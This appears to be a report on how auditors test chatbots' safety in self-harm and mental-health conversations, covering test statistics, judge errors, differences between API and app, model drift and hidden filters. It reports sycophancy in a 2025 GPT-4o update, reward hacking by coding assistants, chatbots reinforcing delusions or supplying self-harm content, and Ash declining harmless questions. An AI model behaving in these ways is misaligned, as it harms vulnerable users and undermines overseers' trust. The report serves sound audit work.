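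Repeating prompts can also make a difference between chatbots look more certain than it is. Stamatis and colleagues ran ten prompts about self-harm and suicide 100 times each and treated the 1,000 replies as independent in their significance tests. If replies to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.3, the 1,000 would provide only as much information as about 33 independent replies. In the first round, Ash gave harmful replies 0.4% of the time and GPT-5.1 44%, a gap large enough to remain significant after correcting for this. In a second round, the rates were 10% for Ash and 13% for GPT-5. The paper reports that difference as statistically significant, but the equivalent of 33 independent replies per model would be too few to establish it.

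### When the judge makes mistakes

An automated judge can miss a real failure or flag a good reply. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable conversations that it correctly passes. If the auditor knows both, they can estimate the true failure rate with a correction that epidemiologists also use for imperfect medical tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

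Suppose the judge flags 2% of conversations and has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. The corrected failure rate is 0.01/0.89, or about 1.1%. In 10,000 conversations, about 112 would be real failures, of which the judge would catch 101. It would also wrongly flag 99 of the other 9,888. About half of its flags would be false alarms, even though it correctly passes 99% of acceptable conversations.

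The result depends heavily on the specificity. At 99.5% the corrected rate would be 1.7%, and at 98% it would be zero, because false alarms alone would explain every flag. Auditors rarely know the specificity this precisely. If clinicians read 200 acceptable conversations and find that the judge wrongly flagged two, the best estimate of specificity is 99%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 96.4% to 99.9%. With an observed rate of 2%, the true failure rate could then be anywhere from zero to slightly more than 2%.

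Missed failures matter most when the judge flags nothing. With no flags in 3,000 conversations, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate, but if the judge catches only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 0.2%. The judge may also catch a smaller share of subtle failures than of blatant ones, in which case an auditor who measured its sensitivity on blatant failures would correct the bound by too little.

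Stamatis and colleagues got many false alarms when they searched 20,000 real conversations with Ash for missed signs of suicide risk or self-injury. A language model judge read every conversation four times. In the first 10,000, psychologists reviewed any session that the judge had flagged at least once and Ash's own filter had not. They found no risk in 231 of the 276 sessions. For the second 10,000, the team required at least three flags out of four, and the psychologists found no risk in 33 of 68. The stricter rule left far fewer sessions to read, but the psychologists didn't review any that the judge had flagged only once or twice. All three failures in the study came from the first 10,000.

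This problem is harder for a developer that screens all its users for people at risk. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages, or 500 in a million, contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. In a million messages, a filter with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would catch 450 of those 500 and wrongly flag almost 10,000 others, so about 4% of its flags would be right. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of the real cases.

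Correcting a classifier against human labels can work well, but not always. Hull and colleagues trained classifiers to detect therapeutic techniques in Ash's replies. In a validation sample, the uncorrected estimate was that 27.8% of conversation segments contained grounding exercises. The correction lowered this to 8.3%, close to the 8.5% in the reference labels. For metaphors and imagery, it lowered the estimate only from 37.4% to 25.0%, still well above the reference figure of 15.6%. These techniques are harmless, but a corrected estimate for a rare harm could also be too high.

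The correction also assumes that somebody knows the right answer. The two psychologists in the Ash audit, who only had to decide whether a session contained risk and whether Ash had offered crisis resources, agreed on 332 of 343 sessions. Broader questions are harder to grade. Kirgis and colleagues had two research assistants grade ChatGPT's replies to simulated users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas, for behaviours such as sycophancy and pushing back. Their grades for individual replies correlated at only 0.41, and each agreed more with the automated judge than with the other assistant. On questions like these, sensitivity and specificity depend partly on whose opinion the auditor chose as the reference. The study's main findings did not change with the choice of grader, which is a better reason to trust them than the agreement figures.

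### Do test conversations resemble real ones?

A chatbot's failure rate in real use depends on what people say to it, so a test can mislead if its mix of conversations differs from the real one. For example, a chatbot might fail in 1% of conversations where the user states a suicidal thought openly and in 20% of those where the user only hints at it. A test with equal numbers of both would give a failure rate of 10.5%. If nine in ten real users in crisis spoke openly, the true rate would be 2.9%, and if nine in ten only hinted, it would be 18.1%. A larger test with the same mix would only measure the 10.5% more precisely.

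Published tests of the same model can give very different results. In one test, 44% of GPT-5.1's replies to prompts written by the Center for Countering Digital Hate were harmful. On SimpleSafetyTests, an older set of plainly unsafe requests, the model gave no unsafe replies in 2,000 runs on suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. Neither figure is a general failure rate for GPT-5.1.

Developers have the real conversations but publish little about how their models handle them. OpenAI chose the examples in its tests because they were likely to produce bad replies, and it warns that the error rates do not represent normal traffic. In an automated evaluation of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, OpenAI found that the October 2025 version of GPT-5 behaved as intended 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. The company also estimated that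 undesired replies on these topics had fallen by 65% in real traffic. It did not give the rate itself in that announcement, so the fall could have been from 10% to 3.5% or from 0.1% to 0.035%.

The Ash study directly compared test results with real use and concluded that the tests exaggerated the danger. Of the 20,000 real conversations, three (0.015%) involved possible self-injury and received no crisis resources. The study found no such lapse in cases of suicide risk. Ash's rates on the test sets ranged from 0.4% to 11.3%. Four of the study's six authors worked for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

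The tests and the review of real conversations measured different things. For the tests, the team used Ash's model alone and scored the content of its replies. For the real conversations, it examined the whole app and counted a failure only when neither the model nor the filter's banner offered crisis resources, so a harmful reply with a helpline number would have passed. The 11.3% is the share of questions about suicide that Ash answered directly. Some of those questions were harmless, such as requests for national statistics, so the figure is not really a failure rate. Ash directly answered only about 5% of the questions that clinicians had rated as very low risk, while the OpenAI models directly answered all of them. Some of Ash's apparent safety on that test therefore comes from not answering questions it should answer.

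The 0.015% failure rate also doesn't show how often the app fails someone in crisis, because it counts all 20,000 conversations, most of which had nothing to do with self-harm. Ash's filter and the judge both flagged 456 conversations, and psychologists confirmed risk in another 80 that the filter had missed. If all 456 involved real risk, the app failed in three of 536 conversations, or about 0.6%. Stamatis and colleagues call their figures a lower bound because nobody read the conversations that the judge hadn't flagged.

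The three failures show how much the scores depend on the definition of failure. In one, the only warning sign was an abbreviation in the user's last message. In another, Ash persuaded the user to contact someone but gave no helpline number. In the third, Ash calmed the user without mentioning crisis resources, and the user later left a grateful comment. An auditor with a different rubric might have passed the last two and failed other conversations that included a helpline number but little else.

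Still, real conversations include cases that test designers may not anticipate. One Ash user explained a private shorthand for suicidal thoughts, then used it later in the chat. The filter missed the later references, but the model recognized them and offered crisis resources. A test made of single messages could not have included this case.

Many tests also begin with a user who is already in distress, but real conversations may reach that point slowly. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, reports that Jared Moore, one of the researchers behind DelusionEval, turned to real chat logs after deciding that simulations were not enough. The Human Line Project, which collects accounts of delusions linked to chatbots, told Mills Rodrigo that only about 5% of its cases began with someone seeking therapy. In separate interviews with nine people who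 had experienced such delusions, more than half had first used a chatbot for practical or work tasks. These figures may not hold for self-harm, because they come from cases of delusion and people choose whether to submit their cases. But they suggest that an auditor should include some conversations that start with ordinary tasks, such as homework or a work email.

Risk can also develop across separate chats, which is why OpenAI introduced its safety summaries. In the company's tests of multiple conversations about suicide and self-harm, the summaries improved safe responses by 39%. Auditors who open a new account for every test get cleaner data, but they can't check whether this safeguard works.

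### When the tester is also a model

Simulated users are another source of error, because a small change to the instructions given to the model playing the user may change how it behaves. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Audit tools of the trade* with Petri, an open-source tool that SIM-VAIL also uses. In Petri, a language model called an automated auditor invents a scenario and plays everyone in it except the model under test. Other models then score the result from 1 to 10.

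The team tested coding assistants for three behaviours, including reward hacking, which means using an unintended workaround to finish an impossible task. They ran each combination of models 20 times, with and without extra material for the automated auditor. Grok 4.5's average score for reward hacking varied with the auditor and the material it had. When the auditor was another copy of Grok 4.5, the score was 4.8, but it fell to 1.3 when the auditor had a real codebase to draw on. When the auditor was GPT-5.6, the score was 1.7, but it rose to 6.1 when the auditor received transcripts of Grok's behaviour on a related test.

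The automated auditor achieved most of the increase with just the summary of the related test, so the transcripts themselves contributed little. The increase disappeared when the team described reward hacking in other words. The extra material had no consistent effect on sycophancy or on compliance with harmful instructions. Slater and colleagues can't say why the codebase lowered the scores. It may have made the automated auditor less inventive, or made the scenario more realistic and the tested model better behaved. If realism was the cause, artificial tests would exaggerate some failures. Nobody has shown whether any of this holds for conversations about self-harm, but an auditor can find out cheaply by running a pilot with two or three different models as the simulated user.

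The scores also depend on which model is the judge. In a revised version of their study, Hull and colleagues repeated the SIM-VAIL protocol with Ash's model. They first reran the published test of GPT-5 and got results close to the originals on 36 of 39 measures, so the protocol gives stable results when its models stay the same. Ash's score for concerning behaviour, where lower is safer, was 1.39 with a Claude model as judge and 2.47 with GPT-5.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than Ash with the Claude judge but slightly worse with GPT-5.2, at 2.55, a difference too small to mean much. Both judges gave these two much better scores than the other chatbots, so an auditor could rely on that broad grouping but not on which of the two came first.

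A more basic problem is that the models used to run and score these tests sometimes don't complete the work. In the rerun, Hull and colleagues first sent the transcripts to GPT-5.2 through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies. A content filter cut off the judge's output partway through, apparently because of the subject matter, and they got complete scores for Ash only by using OpenAI's API directly. In Slater and colleagues' coding tests, the first choice of judge refused so often that they replaced it with a panel of three other models. They also had to drop some results because GPT-5.6 refused to act as the automated auditor.

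A filter is most likely to block the judge's verdict on the worst conversations, so leaving out missing verdicts can understate the failure rate. Suppose 10 of 100 conversations end in a serious failure and a filter blocks the verdict on six of them. An auditor who drops the missing verdicts would report four failures in 94, or 4.3%, when the true rate is 10%. The auditor can guard against this by publishing the number of missing verdicts and also calculating the score with all of them counted as failures.

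## Do tests through the developer interface show what users meet in the app?

Most auditors send their messages through the API, while the public uses the app. The API is cheap and easy to automate. Steel and colleagues at McGill University paid about $42 in API fees for their entire audit of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI, including fees for the automated judges. An auditor can also keep the settings fixed and run the same test again a week later. But the API often lacks parts of the app, so an API test may make a chatbot look more or less dangerous than it is in the app.

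### What an API test leaves out

In the table, "too harsh" means an API test makes the app look less safe than it is, and "too lenient" means the opposite.

| Part of the app | What an API test usually has instead | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions | Only those the auditor writes | Too harsh if the app's instructions include crisis guidance, too lenient if they encourage an agreeable manner |
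| Safety filters | Few or none | Too harsh on harmful replies, too lenient on harmless messages that the app would block |
| Memory of earlier chats | None | Too lenient if memory reinforces despair, too harsh if it carries warning signs forward |
| Routing to another model | One model, chosen by the auditor | Too harsh if the app sends distressed users to a more careful model, too lenient if it gives them a weaker one |
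| Age estimation | No information about age | Too harsh for teenagers whom the app identifies |
| Crisis banner | No banner | Too harsh on whether the user gets a helpline number, no effect on the reply itself |
| Sampling settings | A temperature the auditor can often set | Too lenient if a low temperature hides rare bad replies, too harsh if it is higher than the app's |
| Silent updates | Sometimes a fixed, dated version | Too harsh if an update made the app safer, too lenient if it made the app worse |

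Steel and colleagues describe three layers of safety: the model's training, any checks the developer runs on the API, and further checks in the app. Tests through the API can therefore include checks beyond the model itself, and these vary by company. Google's API runs a child-safety filter by default, while OpenAI offers filtering as a separate, optional service. Many auditors also reach the API through a broker such as OpenRouter, which may pass the request to a host other than the developer.

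Auditors usually can't find out which filters an app has. Google and Meta have released safety filters for other companies to use, but according to Steel and colleagues, neither discloses whether its own chatbot uses them. An auditor therefore has to run the same test through the API and the app to learn whether the API test overstates or understates how often the app gives harmful responses.

### ChatGPT on both interfaces

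Few auditors have compared the developer interface with the app, though Transluce did so in its 2026 evaluation. Kirgis and colleagues compared the two for GPT-4o and GPT-5, using 14 opening messages that involved mania or psychosis, conspiracy theories, or open-ended speculation. After each opening, the language model Kimi K2 played a trusting user for 20 turns. The team ran each opening once per model on each interface, which gave 56 conversations.

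Two research assistants marked every instance of four harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and four protective ones, such as referring the user to outside help. They rated each instance's strength from 1 to 3, and the team averaged the totals per reply. The API test made GPT-4o look much worse than it was in the app. Its score for harmful behaviour was 12.7 through the API but 7.4 in the app, and its protective score was 0.3 through the API but 2.4 in the app.

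The API test may have made GPT-5 look safer than it was in the app. Its harmful scores were 2.0 through the API and 2.3 in the app, a difference well within the margin of error. Its protective scores were 5.1 through the API and 3.2 in the app, so the app may have been less protective, but 14 conversations on each interface are too few to be sure.

Together, these errors exaggerated the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Harmful behaviour fell by 85% through the API, but by 69% in the app. An auditor who used only the API would still have correctly concluded that GPT-5 was safer.

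At first, GPT-4o showed much less delusion reinforcement and escalation in the app than through the API, but after turn 15 the two were about the same. In one app conversation, a research assistant noted that GPT-4o tried to calm the user for the first five turns and recommended professional help, then began to escalate rapidly at around turn 7. A short test would have made the app look safer than it was for people who kept talking.

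The team could not identify the cause of the differences. OpenAI described the API version of GPT-5 as the one then used in ChatGPT, but the system instructions, filters, fine-tuning or numerical precision could still have differed. OpenAI's router for sensitive conversations might explain the result for GPT-4o. It may have sent some of the app's "GPT-4o" conversations to a safer model, and Kirgis and colleagues found no indication that it works through the API.

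Even the app conversations differed from regular use, because the team used ChatGPT's temporary chats. These kept one conversation from influencing the next, but they also removed the effect of memory. The test covered delusions, so the gap between the app and the developer interface may be larger or smaller for self-harm.

### Four products under pressure

Steel and colleagues ran their audit in May and June 2026. They used one language model to try to get harmful content from each chatbot in up to 20 turns, in English and French, and another to judge whether the first had fully succeeded. The content covered six categories of harm from Canada's Bill C-34, including inducing a child to self-harm. They collected 60 valid conversations on each interface.

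| Product | Success through the API | Success in the app | Model in the API | Model in the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% | GPT-5.3-chat | GPT-5.3-mini (93%), GPT-5.5 (7%) |
| Gemini | 62% | 67% | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash (60%), 3.1 Flash-Lite (40%) |
| Claude | 2% | 7% | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 |
| Meta AI | No public API | 5% | None | Not visible to the auditors |

Only ChatGPT's gap between the API and the app is too large to put down to chance, and it is hard to interpret because the app mostly used a different model. The app's extra protection could have come from its safeguards, the model or both. Claude is the cleanest comparison because the model was the same, but there was only one success through the API and four in the app. All four involved sexual images made without consent, not self-harm.

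The self-harm results come from 12 conversations per interface, six about self-harm methods and six about disordered eating. Claude's and Meta AI's apps never fully complied. Gemini's app gave usable information in two of the six conversations about methods. ChatGPT, tested through the API, produced text rationalising severe food restriction in two of the six about eating. These samples are too small to give reliable rates, though they did reveal serious failures.

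The apps also differed in how often they offered crisis resources. Claude's did so in 11 of the 12 self-harm conversations, ChatGPT's in six and Gemini's in five. Across all interfaces, 86% of the resources that appeared did so by turn 4. A chatbot that had not offered one by then rarely did so later, even as the requests became more dangerous. Three of the 49 conversations that included a crisis resource still ended with the chatbot fully complying.

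Meta AI's failure rate was low partly because its filter blocked 87% of the conversations, mostly at harmless opening messages. The filter also sometimes locked the account for 24 hours. The audit counted only harmful content, so it did not penalise either behaviour. It is unclear how much Claude's app relied on a filter, because the McGill brief says in one passage that the filter blocked none of the 60 conversations but in another refers to conversations it blocked.

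The tester in this audit was determined to get harmful content, so the results provide little evidence of how the apps treat someone who hints at despair but asks for nothing dangerous. Routing, memory and crisis banners could matter more in that situation.

### A dispute over missing safeguards

A developer can respond to a bad API result by pointing out that the test bypassed some of its safeguards. This happened before the US midterm elections of November 2026. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had commissioned a test of seven AI products, and *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) announced results. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate. The rate was one in three for Claude and one in ten for ChatGPT.

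According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026), Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the API. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the web.

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) mentions directing people to accurate voting information as one of its safeguards. If the app does this with a notice beside the reply, a grader who reads only the reply would give a wrong answer the same score in the app as through the developer interface, even though the notice might stop some users from being misled. A crisis banner above a harmful reply raises the same problem, so auditors need to score the reply and the rest of the screen separately.

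Gardner's announcement gives no separate figures for the API and the web, so readers can't judge how comparable the results were. The testers could find out by putting the same questions to the same model on both interfaces in the same week, without telling the graders which interface produced each answer. Anthropic could help by listing the safeguards the API lacks. A Las Vegas Sun article about a 2024 test of election answers acknowledged that developer interfaces and web chatbots don't always give the same answers.

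### How auditors test an app

An auditor needs accounts to test the app. Kirgis and colleagues opened new ones with paid ChatGPT subscriptions. Their research assistants copied each message from the simulated user into ChatGPT and pasted the reply back, for 28 conversations of 20 turns each. Manual entry is slow, but the assistants see the product much as a user does.

Steel and colleagues automated this step with software that operated a web browser while logged in to an ordinary account. The software could also detect when the app blocked a conversation, but it could detect a hidden instruction or a filter that quietly rewrote a reply only through differences in the results. Automation depends on the layout of the page and may violate the developer's terms, which can lead to a ban.

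Usage limits can change which model replies during a test. On the McGill team's free account, ChatGPT sometimes started a conversation with GPT-5.5 and switched to the smaller GPT-5.3-mini partway through. An auditor who recorded only the first model would attribute the later replies to the wrong model. Paid accounts may avoid some of these switches, but tests on them don't show what free users get.

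Memory of earlier chats can also affect a chatbot's replies, and phone checks and other measures against bots make it impractical to open a new account for every conversation in a large audit. Steel and colleagues reused accounts and then searched the transcripts for references to earlier chats. They found none, but memory can influence a reply without the chatbot mentioning it.

The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) shows how to measure memory's influence on replies. The researchers had 160 people in five US states ask the same election questions in their own ChatGPT accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. They used the two answers without memory to measure how much replies vary by chance. Answers with and without memory differed more than that in political slant, by 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on a seven-point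 scale. These results are preliminary, and the effect is small.

Memory could have a larger or smaller effect on conversations about self-harm. An auditor could test this by building up histories in test accounts, some with earlier signs of distress and some without, and then sending them all the same new message. Auditors shouldn't ask vulnerable people to test this on themselves.

Age is harder to simulate. Steel and colleagues found that none of the four products verified age at sign-up, so an auditor can open an account with a teenager's date of birth wherever the product admits teenagers. Such an account shows how the app treats teenagers who give their real age. For users who claim to be adults, ChatGPT uses a model that estimates age from signals such as how long the account has existed, when the person is active and how they use it. A new test account has little such history, so ChatGPT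 may treat it differently from a real teenager's account. The team found no error rates for age estimation in the company disclosures it examined.

Even a carefully run test may give a different result when repeated. Steel and colleagues tried each combination of product, interface, language and request up to three times, and in 27% of the combinations the outcome varied between attempts. Some of this variation came from their simulated user, which wrote new messages each time. Developers may also give different users different versions of an app, or change the app during the test.

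Once a developer withdraws a model, outsiders can't repeat the test unless the model's weights are public. They can still have new judges score the saved conversations, but they can't try a new question or check whether a surprising reply was a fluke. A useful record of an app test also includes the date, country, subscription, account settings, displayed model name and any banners, because the transcript omits most of what might have changed between tests.

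### Detecting that the model has changed

A model can change while its name stays the same. Kirgis and colleagues compared their early October 2025 API results for GPT-5 with mid-August results on the same 14 openings. In August, the automated judge had found about ten times as much harmful as protective behaviour. In October, it found much more protective than harmful behaviour. GPT-4o's results stayed about the same, so a change in the testing procedure is a less likely explanation. The GPT-5 version's name ended in "latest", so OpenAI had not promised to keep it fixed. Even so, an auditor who cited the August result in October would have given an outdated description of the model's behaviour.

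Auditors can look for such changes by comparing samples of replies. Kirgis and colleagues cite a paper by Gao, Liang and Guestrin that calls this "model equality testing". Suppose an auditor sends 50 harmless prompts 20 times each in March and again in June. For each prompt, the auditor measures how different the replies are, for example by the share of words they have in common, and calculates:

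change = average difference between a March reply and a June reply − average difference between two replies from the same month

If nothing has changed, the result should be close to zero. To see how far from zero it could be by chance, the auditor shuffles the March and June labels within each prompt and recalculates, perhaps 1,000 times. If the real figure is larger than 990 of the shuffled ones, a result this extreme would occur by chance about 1% of the time. The auditor needs no access to the model's internals, and harmless prompts are unlikely to trigger a ban.

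Frequent checks need a stricter threshold. An auditor who tests every week and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm each time has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the model never changes.

Changes in rare failures are much harder to detect. An auditor would need about 80 independent conversations on each date to have an 80% chance of detecting that a failure rate had doubled from 20% to 40%. If the rate had doubled from 1% to 2%, the auditor would need about 2,300 on each date.

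An auditor who tracks only an overall safety score can also miss a change of model. Google replaced one Gemini model with a newer one during the McGill audit, and the team tested both through the API. The overall success rate rose only from 58% to 62%, but it fell from 10 of 12 to 4 of 12 in the self-harm conversations and rose from 1 of 6 to 6 of 6 in the cyberbullying ones. These samples are small, and neither shift would be statistically significant after allowing for the six categories compared.

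An auditor who detects a change can't tell from the comparison what caused it. New weights, different system instructions, a new filter or a different temperature can all alter the replies, and so can the current date in the instructions. Finding out whether the chatbot has become safer requires another round of safety tests.

If the comparison shows no difference, the model may still have changed in ways the prompts did not reveal. Harmless questions, for example, won't activate a router that responds only to distress. The developer could also recognise the auditor's prompts and answer them with the old model. An auditor who saved no replies from before an update can't make the comparison.

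## What stays hidden without access to training and filtering?

An auditor can't tell from a chatbot's replies which component is keeping them safe, even when the chatbot hasn't changed, because very different systems can get the same test score.

### Two systems with the same score

Suppose a chatbot's model writes a harmful reply in 2% of risky conversations, and a safety filter catches 80% of those replies before the user sees them. Users then see a harmful reply in 0.4% of risky conversations. Another chatbot has no filter, but its model fails in only 0.4% of the same conversations. An auditor who sees only the outputs would give both chatbots the same score, however many conversations the test included. The general relationship is:

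visible failure rate = model's failure rate × (1 − filter's catch rate)

The auditor can measure the visible rate but can't work out the other two numbers from it.

The difference matters when conditions change. If teenagers begin to talk about suicide in new slang, and the filter catches only half of the harmful replies in those conversations, the filtered chatbot's visible rate rises to 1%, while the unfiltered chatbot's rate stays at 0.4%, provided that both models understand the slang as well as the old wording. If the filter breaks down, or another company builds a product on the same model without it, users will see the full 2%, five times the rate the auditor reported. A steady visible rate can also hide changes that cancel out. If an update doubled the model's failure rate to 4% and the developer tightened the filter to catch 90%, the visible rate would still be 0.4%.

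An auditor could test the new slang only after thinking of it. The auditor would then need about 3,000 independent conversations in each style for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.4% to 1%. With access to a version that has the filter switched off, the auditor could detect the difference between 0.4% and 2% with about 730 conversations on each version. Filters sometimes leave traces, such as the blank replies in DistressBench, but a filter that discards a draft and has the model write another may leave none.

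### The missing records

Developers keep several kinds of record that could answer questions the replies can't. Each also has gaps of its own.

| Record | What it would settle | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and its filtering | Whether the model learned from material that romanticises self-harm, and whether the auditor's prompts were in the data | How much any of this affected the replies |
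| Human ratings and reward signals | Whether training favoured agreeing with users over questioning a hopeless belief | How the model behaves with people unlike the raters |
| Filter thresholds and miss rates | How much of a low failure rate is due to the filter, and which messages get past it | Failures that neither the filter nor a reviewer noticed |
| Internal tests | Which weaknesses the developer knew about at launch, and which it never tested for | Problems that nobody thought of |
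| Incident logs | What the product did when a real user was in danger | Cases that nobody reported to the developer |

Little about training and filtering is public. The Stanford research centre CRFM grades developers on what they disclose, and its *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave the o3 model no points for data-processing methods, outside access to training data, or summaries of user feedback. OpenAI had said that its data pipeline included "rigorous filtering" and that it used safety classifiers to keep out harmful material, such as sexual content involving minors. That description doesn't show how the filters treated text about self-harm. A strict filter might remove posts that encourage suicide along with survivors' accounts of recovery, which could leave the model worse at recognising distress.

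OpenAI did get credit for publishing results from versions of o3 with and without its safeguards. An auditor would need a comparison like this to tell the two chatbots in the example apart, but the results Stanford CRFM cites are for biological and cybersecurity risks, not self-harm. The grades apply to a model from 2025, so they may not describe what OpenAI discloses about newer ones.

Casper and colleagues point out that an auditor who knows what the developer has already tested can concentrate on the rest. In February 2026 OpenAI announced it had new evaluations that simulate long conversations about mental health, but outsiders can't tell from the announcement which situations they cover. Saltz and Leibowicz report that participants at a March 2026 workshop, who included AI company staff, broadly agreed that developers shouldn't rely on grading their own systems against their own rubrics.

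Outsiders may not even know what a filter looks for. A woman who had reported another ChatGPT user's behaviour to OpenAI alleges in her *Complaint* (2026) that the company had an internal classifier for "Mass Casualty Weapons" that did not appear in any of its public safety documents. The allegation concerns violence, but an auditor of self-harm safeguards has the same difficulty finding out which categories exist.

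### How user ratings helped to make GPT-4o too agreeable

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated users' doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company acknowledged that this could be a risk to mental health. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

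OpenAI traces the problem to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the developer scores the model's replies and makes high-scoring ones more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether the reply is correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

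A small change in weighting can reverse which reply training favours. Suppose a user complains that all their friends are against them. In this invented example, a reply that gently questions the complaint scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while one that simply agrees scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user approval makes up 25% of the total, the questioning reply scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.675. At 30%, the agreeable reply scores higher, by 0.69 to 0.68. OpenAI's account doesn't give the real weights, so outsiders can't check its explanation, which the company called an early assessment.

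OpenAI's pre-launch tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company's launch process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI finished the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and it changed the system instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

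An outside auditor with suitable prompts could have found the problem during those few days. But OpenAI hadn't actively announced the update, and it later admitted giving too little information about the changes in its release notes. To find the problem before the launch, an auditor would have needed access to the company's records. The new reward signal would have been a good reason to test for excessive agreement, and the list of launch tests would have shown that nobody was testing for it.

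Access to the records might not have prevented the release. OpenAI had all of this information, as well as the testers' doubts, and decided that the positive results mattered more. It has since promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch. An outside auditor could have argued for a delay, but would have needed some power over the decision to prevent the release.

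### What the Raine complaint alleges about moderation

The Raine family's lawsuit shows in unusual detail what a filter might record about one user. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam Raine's messages for self-harm content between September 2024 and April 2025, scoring 181 of them above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. The last photograph Adam uploaded, which the complaint describes as showing preparations for his suicide, scored 0%.

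If these figures are right, a product that acted only on filter scores above 90% would have responded to 23 messages, while one that acted on scores above 50% would have responded to 181. Neither would have responded to the photograph. A system that looked at the account's history might have treated the photograph as dangerous even though the image classifier did not.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems never stopped any of Adam's conversations, although the company already blocked requests for copyrighted text. This strongly suggests that OpenAI had the technical means to intervene, but it doesn't establish that ending the conversation would have been the right intervention, because an abrupt refusal has its own risks. An auditor would need to know what each flag triggered, such as a helpline number, a different model or a review by a person.

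It is also unclear where the scores came from. The complaint presents them as recorded by OpenAI's own systems, but it attributes the photograph's score to the Moderation API, which OpenAI also offers to other software developers. If the family's lawyers got the scores by running the chats through that service, the scores would show how that classifier rates the messages, not what ChatGPT's filter recorded or did at the time. OpenAI's logs could show whether its systems recorded these scores during the chats.

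OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. The company argued in its court filing that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) objects that the original complaint quoted selected parts of the chats without enough context. The company submitted the transcripts to the court under seal, and reported in December 2025 that the family wanted only part of them to stay sealed. The statement doesn't address the moderation scores.

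Both sides' counts could be accurate. According to the complaint, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did, but that total would include any reply that urged him to call a suicide helpline. ChatGPT could also have referred him to help more than 100 times and still given harmful replies in the same conversations. An auditor would have to read the messages in order, alongside a record of the filter's actions.

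Courts can force companies to hand over chatbot records. In December 2026 a US federal judge ordered OpenAI to release ChatGPT records connected to a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, with most redactions removed (The News International, *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits*, 2026). But lawsuits cover people who have already come to harm. To judge a filter, an auditor would also need records of users it flagged who came to no harm, and of users in danger whom it missed.

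### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues made five criticisms of audits that rely only on inputs and outputs. Cathy O'Neil, who runs an algorithmic auditing company, answered each one in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog, mathbabe. She mostly audits algorithms that make decisions about people, so some of her answers don't apply to chatbots.

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box testing can't give an auditor a general understanding of a system. Nobody can try every possible input, so auditors must guess which ones matter, and they tend to miss unusual failures. O'Neil replies that she doesn't have to guess, because she uses all the historical data she can get on how an algorithm treated real people, which the company provides or a regulator insists on. Outsiders who test chatbots for self-harm risks rarely have such data. Casper and colleagues would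 also class much of it as outside-the-box access, so O'Neil's method is a better argument for opening a developer's records than for relying on the auditor's own prompts.

They also object that an auditor can't study a system's components separately. O'Neil agrees, but says an audit should determine whether something is going wrong and leave the cause to the people who fix it. She is right if the audit only judges the chatbot as it is today, because a harmful reply is just as harmful whichever component failed. But parents, schools and regulators also use an audit to judge whether the chatbot will be safe next month. In the filter example, that depends on which component is preventing harmful replies.

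Casper and colleagues argue that black-box results can mislead because they depend on the auditor's choice of inputs, and because a developer who knows the test can correct those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. O'Neil accepts flawed reasoning inside an algorithm that consistently passes a good set of tests. Casper and colleagues have the stronger case here, because O'Neil's standard works better for a lending algorithm with thousands of recorded decisions than for rare failures in long conversations, which a few hundred simulated chats can easily miss.

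The two sides are closer on explanations. Casper and colleagues warn that a language model's explanation of its own decision often doesn't reflect how it reached that decision. O'Neil considers explanations of algorithms almost always worthless and would rather test for harm. On either view, an auditor testing for encouragement of self-harm shouldn't treat a chatbot's explanation of a dangerous reply as evidence.

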